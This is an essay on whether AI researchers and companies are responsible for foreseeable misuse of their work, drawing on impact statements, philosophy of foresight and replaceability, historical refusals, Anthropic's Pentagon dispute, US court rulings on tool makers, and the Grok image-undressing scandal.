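In 2020, NeurIPS required researchers to include a broader impact statement covering both good and bad consequences of their work. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could write that they saw no foreseeable consequence for society. About 9 per cent of submissions lacked the statement, and most of the others had one of about 100 words.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, put the 1,899 published papers in random order and read their statements until new ones added little, which took 300. They then counted how often certain themes came up:

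| What the statement mentioned | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Who might feel the effects | 64% |
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias or fairness | 24% |
| Privacy, including surveillance | 19% |
| The environment | 10% |
| No foreseeable or harmful consequences, because the work was theoretical | 9% |
| Employment | 6% |
| Media, especially misinformation | 6% |

In an earlier study, Birhane's team found almost no discussion of harm in 100 highly cited papers. The two studies cover different papers, but the contrast suggests that many researchers had left out harms because nobody asked about them, and could name some once a conference did. Researchers could often discuss the effects of theoretical work too. In 27 statements, they gave the theoretical nature of their work as a reason to expect no consequences, or at least no harmful ones, but in another 30 they described a paper as theoretical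 and still discussed its possible effects.

The quality of the statements varied widely. One team wrote that its easier method for making images could help people produce harmful deepfakes. Another warned that genetic risk scores work best for people of European ancestry and so might widen health gaps. But some authors declared that their work had no negative effects, and one statement ended by observing that any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and error) might find a military use, which is true of the whole field and gives nobody a reason to do anything differently.

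Researchers do not seem to have tried very hard to foresee how their work will be used. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. They tended to see the statement as a burden, and most spent less than two hours on it. In 2023 Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from several specialties, who generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no established procedure for it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly. These groups are small, but if they are typical, much of the failure to foresee misuse comes from not looking for it, and Polanyi's argument is no excuse for that.

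Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that impact statements could reduce both negligence and recklessness, since authors have to consider the risks and may propose precautions. The argument about negligence is convincing, but proposing precautions reduces recklessness only if someone takes them. About a quarter of the statements indicated who should act, sometimes naming people closer to deployment, such as practitioners and companies. An author who describes a danger, leaves it to others to address and publishes anyway may have gone from being negligent to being reckless.

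Since then the requirement has become lighter. According to the guidance for the NeurIPS checklist, which replaced the statement, a better image generator has a direct path to deepfakes, but a general algorithm for speeding up the training of any neural network does not. This distinction is sensible because it concentrates on uses that authors can realistically foresee. ICML, another leading conference, introduced an impact statement in 2024 but offered a stock sentence for authors who felt they had nothing particular to highlight, which lets them avoid thinking about how their work might be used.

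### Foreseeing a kind of use and foreseeing an act

No one at the university team could have foreseen that a particular boy would make a fake nude of a particular classmate. They might well have foreseen that some people would make such pictures. The philosopher Daniel Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, separates these two kinds of foresight, and also separates what someone did foresee from what they could have foreseen. Applied to the firm that sold the app, this gives four possible tests for blame:

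| | This particular picture | Pictures of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Actual foresight | The firm knew the boy would make it | The firm knew users were making fake nudes |
| Reasonable foreseeability | The firm could have known the boy would make it | The firm could have known users would make fake nudes |

Requiring someone to foresee the particular outcome demands too much. Miller discusses the case of Jeff, who as a teenager sets about becoming a jerk and decades later fires some employees very rudely. Young Jeff couldn't have foreseen those firings, but he could have foreseen that he would treat somebody badly, and that much foresight seems enough. In another case, a secretary reads a spy novel instead of recording her colleagues' blood types for a school project by her boss's daughter. A colleague later dies after an accident because the paramedics don't know his blood type. The secretary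 neglected her task, but blaming her for the death would be unfair, because nobody would expect skipping a school survey to lead to a death.

Moral blame requires foresight of a kind of harm, but philosophers disagree over whether the person must actually have foreseen it. Miller argues that someone can do everything she should to inform herself and still miss a danger she could have foreseen. If blameless ignorance excuses people, as many philosophers believe, she isn't to blame. He concludes that those philosophers should require actual foresight.

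Careless researchers can still be to blame for misuse they did not foresee. In Miller's example, Dr. Adams gives a patient a drug without knowing that the patient is fatally allergic to it. He is still to blame, because he chose not to look at the medical records and knew that such records often mention allergies. A researcher who does not review how her work could be misused, knowing that such reviews often reveal problems, is in much the same position. Her moral duty is mainly to look for possible misuse by thinking about likely users and asking people who know more about them, which she can do even if her predictions turn out to be poor.

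Courts also consider kinds of harm, but they usually judge by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, a developer in the United States owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. Its duties concerning emotional harm and reputation are more limited, which would matter to the classmate.

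Under British law, people may be liable for harm even if they couldn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapor exploded and burned him badly. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for him because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp. It didn't matter that the burns were worse than expected or that the accident was so unusual. The judges did not blame the boy for meddling, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the workmen's employer would be liable if an adult had done the damage on purpose.

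Whether researchers can foresee a harm depends largely on how broadly it is described. Every toolmaker can foresee "misuse", but hardly anyone can foresee "a fake nude made with a phone on a school bus". A reasonable rule is that the description should be specific enough to suggest a precaution. The workmen could have guarded against the risk of burns by leaving somebody with the lamps, and an app company can guard against the risk of fake nudes by adding a filter. The bare possibility of military use suggests no precaution to a theorist. By this rule, the lab and the firm in the fake-photograph case could foresee the harm, and so could the university team if it published after newspapers had begun to report such pictures.

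### Public warnings as evidence

If responsibility depends on foresight, people have a reason not to reveal what they foresee. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, describe this problem for AI companies, whose leaders have warned loudly about their own technology. Product liability depends largely on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company knew about it, and juries can add punitive damages if the company knew of a danger and released the product anyway. The companies that warn most honestly therefore create the best evidence against themselves, and VandeHei and Allen expect their lawyers to push for less candor. They also expect defense lawyers to reply that the companies spoke about the dangers often and worked hard to reduce them.

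General warnings probably hurt a company in court less than the column implies. A chief executive who says that AI could be catastrophic has not foreseen a specific harm such as fake nudes of schoolchildren. Staying silent also protects a company less than it might expect, because a court deciding what a reasonable developer would have foreseen can consider what competitors were saying. An internal test report is much more damaging, because it can show that the company knew about the exact kind of harm that occurred.

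Suppose that an app has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm worth $20 million, and that victims without internal records win half their cases. A filter would cost $1 million and reduce the chance to 1 per cent. If the company tests the app, its records let victims win every time, and if it found the problem and did nothing, a jury adds $60 million. Leaving aside the cost of the test, the company can expect to pay:

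- $1 million if it never tests (10% × 50% × $20 million);
- $8 million if it tests and releases the app unchanged (10% × $80 million);
- $1.2 million if it tests and adds the filter ($1 million + 1% × $20 million).

The filter would prevent $1.8 million of expected harm for $1 million, yet the company does best by never finding out that it needs one. With other figures, testing would be worth the money, but the example shows why liability alone can fail. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is especially worrying because society depends on them to discover those risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating properly. If the law required the test, the company could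 no longer save money by skipping it, and its best remaining option would be to add the filter.

### Forecasts that somebody could score

Impact statements show what researchers are willing to write and patents show what happened afterwards, but neither measures how well researchers can foresee uses. To measure that, somebody would have to record forecasts at publication and score them years later. When a conference accepts a paper, its authors could state the probability that within five years the work will contribute to, say, a surveillance patent or a tool for making fake nudes. Other researchers in the field, and some people outside it, would answer the same questions.

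A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 30 of 100 papers end up contributing to surveillance patents:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5% for every paper | 0.27 |
| Outsider who knows only the field's past rate | 30% for every paper | 0.21 |
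| Well-informed colleague | 70% for the 30 papers, 10% for the rest | 0.03 |

If real results looked like this, authors could hardly call the uses of their work unforeseeable, because a colleague had foreseen them. If nobody predicted better than the outsider, Polanyi would be right about single papers, although researchers could still know the odds for their field. If even the past rate predicted poorly, the case for blaming researchers for unexpected uses would be much weaker.

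The NeurIPS statements from 2020 are now six years old, so researchers could already compare the uses their authors mentioned with later patents and reported incidents. The statements contain few probabilities, though, and the comparison would miss some of the worst outcomes because people who misuse a method rarely apply for a patent. A new study would also have to keep authors' names separate from their forecasts, because authors who expect their answers to be used against them in a lawsuit have good reason to understate the probability of harm.

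## Does it matter if one researcher or firm refuses?

Even a researcher who foresees a misuse may think it pointless to refuse the work, because somebody else will do it. This is the replaceability argument. It concerns how much a refusal changes, which has a simple formula:

difference made by refusing = size of the harm × (probability of the harm if she takes part − probability if she refuses)

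Suppose a project could cause a harm of 1,000 units, with a probability of 0.30 if a researcher takes part and 0.29 if she refuses. Her refusal prevents 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units of expected harm. She would be exaggerating if she claimed to have prevented all 300 units of the project's expected harm. But if the units are lives, preventing ten expected deaths is a good reason to look for another job.

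The second probability is the hard one to estimate, because a researcher who takes part never finds out what would have happened without her. It could vary a great deal:

| What happens after she refuses | Probability of the harm | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| An equally careful person replaces her after a short delay | 0.29 | 10 |
| Several colleagues follow her and the project shrinks | 0.20 | 100 |
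| A less careful person replaces her | 0.32 | −20 |

In the last row her refusal makes things worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument for his company's existence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a careful company can make AI less risky overall than it would be without that company, partly because rivals copy its safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and that its safety practices are not good enough to make up for this. Anyone with an interesting, well-paid job also has a motive to believe that their replacement would be worse.

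A refusal can also do good by delaying a harm it can't stop. If an "undress" app would produce 20 fake nudes a day, and a rival needs 90 days to build a similar one, an engineer who refuses to build the first app prevents 1,800 pictures.

### Glover on making no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take the excuse "someone else will do it" very seriously, but he thought it was very hard to dispute, especially for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

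Glover distinguished acts that make a tiny difference from acts that make none, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes. In his most famous example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a hundred beans each. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but they all lose their whole lunch. Glover's principle of divisibility counts each bandit's harm as a hundredth of the total, or one lunch, rather than zero. By the same principle, a student who makes a method for tracking pedestrians slightly more accurate has a small share in the surveillance that results.

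But the principle doesn't defeat the replaceability argument. If another bandit is waiting to take any beans that are left, a bandit who stays at home doesn't save anyone's lunch. Glover accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought such acts were rarer than people suppose because effects can spiral. A vote for a losing party may help keep the party alive, for instance, and an engineer's resignation may encourage others to resign.

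He also worried that people who accepted this view would use it to excuse terrible behavior, and he discussed whether it might be better to keep it secret. Secrecy is an awkward thing to consider for a moral principle, but the worry is reasonable because engineers at every AI company can tell themselves that a rival would do their work if they refused, and some of them will be mistaken.

The main reply is that taking part in a wrong matters even when refusing would not change the outcome. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he declines, a more enthusiastic man will take the job. Williams thought that a theory concerned only with outcomes leaves out George's integrity, meaning his special responsibility for what he does. Glover called a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn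 principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that a person can at least refuse to let lies enter the world through him.

This reply is right about blame. A hired killer can't excuse himself by proving that another killer was available. For the same reason, Wiener's refusal to send his paper to a missile scientist made sense, even though he knew the man could get it elsewhere.

The appeal to integrity works less well when it is unclear whether the work is wrong. Making a fake nude of a classmate is wrong whoever does it. If training a general-purpose model is wrong, it is because of what the model is likely to lead to, so the researcher has to estimate the probabilities again. Acting on integrity can also harm other people. If George refuses the job, the enthusiastic man who takes it might make weapons that kill twenty people whom George's would not have killed.

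### What followed earlier refusals

In February 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to consider withholding his results. Szilard wanted to hide whether a splitting uranium atom releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway in March and April, and the Americans who had been holding back their own papers then published too. Before the end of April, scientists in Germany had written to their government about the possibilities.

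Few physicists seem to have thought about the matter as much as Szilard did. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. But nuclear physicists thought a bomb was still too distant to examine carefully, and assumed that the next generation would build it if anybody did.

A second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. American journals also began withholding papers on fission, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped and warned Stalin that the Americans were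 probably working on a bomb.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not going to have a bomb. The project continued without him. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and contributed to treaties limiting nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons. Applying the formula on the day he left would have missed these later effects of his refusal.

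Biologists managed a much more complete pause. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

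The pause was easier to maintain because only a few laboratories could do the research and most of them depended on public grants. It was also short and covered specific experiments, so the scientists lost little by waiting. But the pause is weak evidence that refusing prevents disasters, because the feared epidemics didn't happen after the research resumed either.

Google's refusal in 2018 is closer to the situation an AI company faces today. Thousands of its employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google said it would not renew its contract and pledged not to design AI for weapons. Palantir became a leading supplier to the program, and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million to expand the system. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles, co-wrote the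 announcement and argued in it that democracies should lead in AI.

Protest changed what Google did for several years, but it did not stop Maven, for which the Pentagon had several willing contractors. Nearly everyone who could do the biologists' experiments supported their refusal. Szilard's first attempt failed because of a single laboratory. These few cases can't prove a rule, but they fit the idea that refusal succeeds when few people can do the work and most of them refuse.

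### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, against using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

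In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The order also restricts contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department.

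Anthropic went to court twice because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that the department had ample support for its view that Claude was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

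As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

The day after Anthropic refused, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, although critics doubted that the wording would restrict the department much. Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish these limits, if they do restrict the department. Otherwise, Anthropic lost the work and the department lost very little. The department said it did not want to use AI for either of the prohibited purposes, which makes it even harder to estimate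 how much the refusal reduced the probability of such uses.

### How much time a refusal buys

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though its forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

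Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later models, and he proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the AI Futures Project's model to both waits:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
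| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
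| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |

The waits don't gain more time because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two, and none of these measures comes close to that. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

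These estimates are less independent than they look, since they all come from the same model of how AI will speed up AI research. Lifland also stresses that his figures for the longer wait are the middle of a very wide range. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be a year rather than 2 or 3 days.

Another way to estimate how quickly others would replace a firm is to measure how far behind they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best model that anyone can download. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

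If the leading company withheld a new model, people could probably download a comparable one within a few months, and other companies with closed models might match it sooner. Three months is long enough to fix many software flaws that a model could exploit, but much too short to negotiate a treaty.

A replacement may still take longer than the lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The followers can also learn from the leaders' products and from seeing what is possible, so if the leaders stopped, the followers might slow down too.

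### Refusing together

Suppose five companies could each build a system that might cause 1,000 units of harm. If one company stops, the probability of that harm falls from 0.30 to 0.29, which reduces the expected harm by 10 units. If all five stop, the probability falls to 0.05, which reduces the expected harm by 250 units. That is five times the 50 units they would predict by multiplying one company's effect by five. Each company can therefore truthfully say that it would achieve little by stopping alone, even though all five would achieve a great deal by stopping together.

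The best argument for calls to stop or slow down together is that one researcher or firm refusing alone may change little. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. No leading lab did. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in." Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

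AI company employees have made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 of them had signed by September, says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it.

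Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, all within nine hours of one another. Amodei's November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. He rejected a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

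Lifland supports much of the plan but doubts that an American slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He takes the replaceability argument seriously, because if a Chinese company carries on, a pause by five American companies has the same weakness as a pause by one.

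David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is suspicious of the companies' motives. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In September he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

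The example of the five companies answers his question. A company doesn't need permission to slow down, but it may give up its lead for very little benefit unless its rivals have to slow down too. His charge of capture needs a more careful answer, because a large company can afford auditors more easily than a new one, and rules that slow everybody can protect whoever is ahead. But Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability, which would be odd positions for someone who only wanted protection. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by applying the costly duties only to companies that train the most powerful models.

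### Public choices in private hands

Refusal also raises a question of authority, because voters choose the government that runs the army but not Anthropic's chief executive. If a company can decide which lawful uses the army may make of its product, it has a say in military policy that nobody gave it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related objection to AI companies regulating themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

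The strength of the objection depends on how replaceable the company is. If the army can buy a similar model elsewhere, the government can still do what it wants, and the company is much like a printer who won't print a party's leaflets. If nobody else can supply one, the refusal may prevent much harm, but it also lets a private company overrule an elected government. A company therefore can't easily claim both that its refusal is decisive and that it leaves public policy alone.

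Even so, the objection doesn't show that a company must sell whatever the law permits. Laws often lag behind technology, and a government can decline to buy a product with conditions attached. The department went further when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If a company can lose the rest of its government business for refusing a condition, fewer companies will refuse, even when they have moral objections.

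### Whether rivals fill the gap

The dispute about replaceability is largely factual, so evidence could settle much of it. For each refusal, someone would need to find out whether a rival supplied the same thing, how long that took, and whether the rival was more or less careful. In Anthropic's case, OpenAI's contract was announced a day later, but the important questions are whether the department used another company's model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and whether it did so later than it would have with Claude. Much of that information is probably secret.

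Anthropic's training delay will be easier to study. If other companies release equally capable models when forecasters had expected them before the delay, the six-week delay did little to slow the field. If the whole field falls behind those forecasts, the delay may have slowed other companies too, although a shortage of chips could have the same effect. One delay can't settle the question, so forecasters would have to record their predictions before each new refusal and check them afterwards.

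## Does the user's choice end the maker's responsibility?

A firm that goes ahead with a risky tool can still argue that somebody else chose to do the harm. The firm in the fake-photograph case might admit that it foresaw fake nudes, and even that no rival would have sold a similar app, but still insist that the boy chose to make the picture of his classmate. His act is an intervening choice, a free act by another person that comes between a maker's act and the harm.

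### Where the chain breaks

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic legal account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, although it would not have happened without the cigarette. They thought lawyers and ordinary people stop tracing a harm backwards when they reach a free, deliberate and informed act. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, the smoker would still have caused the forest fire.

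The American philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a similar rule for ethics in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). Under it, a person is not morally responsible for a harm if someone else, knowing the relevant circumstances, then causes it intentionally or recklessly. For example, critics blamed Martin Luther King for the violence that followed civil rights demonstrations, but Gewirth replied that King's opponents were responsible.

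If this principle is taken literally, the firm, the lab and the university team would not be responsible, because the boy knew what he was doing. Neither would a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer who has just said he will stab his brother. The King example is convincing largely because King had an excellent reason to march and opposed the violence.

People therefore usually make exceptions when the maker encouraged the act, knew of it, could easily have prevented it, or profited from it. Encouragement is the clearest case, since a maker who urges people to do something can't claim to be surprised when they do it. Knowledge matters more the more specific it is. The shopkeeper knows about one customer and one brother, while every knife seller knows that some knives are used to stab people.

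In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator could easily have prevented a theft. He was working alone in a house and went out for two hours to get wallpaper, leaving the front door unlocked although the owner's wife had asked him to shut it properly. A thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The court made the decorator pay, because locking a door is meant to keep thieves out. It would be odd if the thief's free choice excused the person whose job was to prevent theft.

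Profit is the weakest exception, since a petrol station can profit from selling fuel to a getaway driver without being responsible for the robbery. Profit matters mostly because it gives a company a motive to ignore what it knows.

### General tools in American courts

In its main cases on general tools, the US Supreme Court focused more on whether the maker took part in the user's wrongdoing than on whether the user's choice broke the causal chain.

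In *Sony* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers taped television programs. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Most people taped a program to watch it later, which the Court considered lawful. In *Grokster* (2005), it ruled unanimously against two companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for music piracy, and their advertising income grew as people copied more. The Court noted, though, that failing to filter out piracy would not by itself make the maker of such a tool liable.

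In *Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group, which had used their services to recruit. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group much like any other user, and the relatives had not connected the companies closely enough to the attack.

Two years later, Mexico lost its suit against seven American gun manufacturers, which it accused of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which denied that a gun maker becomes an accomplice whenever it fails to make an independent shop obey the law. Mexico had also complained about designs meant to appeal to cartel members, such as a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary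 Emiliano Zapata. The Court answered that law-abiding people might want these guns too.

The most recent of these rulings is the hardest on victims. Record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who pirated music. They argued that Cox kept those customers for their subscription fees while cutting off people who didn't pay their bills, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded them $1 billion, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox was not liable for contributing to the piracy, because knowing about it did not amount to intending it.

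The tests apply to the fake-photograph case roughly as follows:

| Ruling | Test | The photo app |
|---|---|---|
| *Sony* (1984) | Selling a tool does not make the seller liable for customers' copying if the tool has substantial lawful uses. | The firm is safe, because people use the app to restore old photographs. |
| *Grokster* (2005) | A company is liable if it distributes a tool in order to promote unlawful use, as its words or actions show. | The firm is liable if it advertised fake nudes, but not merely because it had no filter. |
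| *Taamneh* (2023) | A company aids a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it. | General complaints are probably not enough. Special help for a user it knew was making fakes might be. |
| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | A manufacturer is not an accomplice merely because it knows that some sellers break the law and doesn't stop them. | The lab is not an accomplice merely because it knows that some app companies misuse its model. |
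| *Cox* (2026) | A company contributes to customers' piracy only if it encourages it or supplies a service tailored to it. | Ignoring the complaints does not make the firm liable. |

So the firm would probably escape liability under every test, although it looked reckless by ordinary moral standards. The record companies' case against Cox contained three of the four usual exceptions: knowledge, profit and an available precaution. Only proof that Cox encouraged infringement, or that its service had no substantial lawful use, would have helped them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other grounds for liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

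Cox has a decent claim to leniency because its only real precaution was to disconnect people, who, as Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning of Contributory Liability in Copyright Cases* mentions, use the internet for everything from homework to telemedicine. A photo app, by contrast, can refuse one request and carry out the next. But the Court's test doesn't depend on how burdensome a precaution is, so a firm that could easily filter requests could try to rely on the test as well.

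These rulings also settle less about AI than they seem to. *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* are about copyright, and *Taamneh* is about an anti-terrorism law. The gun ruling applied a statute that bars most suits against gun makers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that the statute makes an exception when a maker knowingly breaks a law on gun sales and the violation is a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count legally. The chain of causes Mexico alleged ran through dealers, smugglers and gunmen who all made their own choices, so it would have been an excellent test of Hart and Honoré's idea. The Court didn't reach the question of proximate cause because it found no aiding.

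All five tests concern liability for joining in somebody else's wrong. A victim can avoid them by arguing that the maker itself did something wrong, such as selling a badly designed product. Several people have argued this in lawsuits over Grok.

### What happened with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, xAI added a one-click feature for editing pictures, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. Users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask for changes. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok often posted the results publicly on X. Musk joined in a milder version of the trend by reposting edited pictures of Bill Gates and himself in bikinis.

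The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-based campaign group. It examined 20,000 randomly chosen images from the 4.6 million that Grok generated over 11 days, and estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in that time, including about 23,000 of children.

The estimate of 23,000 for children is one in 200 of the total, so it implies only about 100 such pictures in the sample. With so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, before allowing for mistakes about a person's age or what counts as sexualized. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't support treating that number as a minimum. The New York Times made a more conservative estimate of at least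 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

Neither total shows how many people had agreed to the pictures. Baldocchi reports in *Defective by Design* that the detection company Copyleaks traced the trend to adult performers who asked Grok for sexual images of themselves, before other users requested such images of people who hadn't consented. Even if only one in ten of the adult pictures lacked consent, hundreds of thousands of the pictures would have been of victims.

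### The pen and the prompt

A popular account on X that supports Musk said that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for writing something bad, since the person holding the pen decides what to write. Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X repeated this in an official statement. Lacsina adds in *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable* that the company promised permanent bans and cooperation with the police.

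Threatening to punish users is reasonable, but it doesn't clear xAI of responsibility, because a user and a company can both be at fault.

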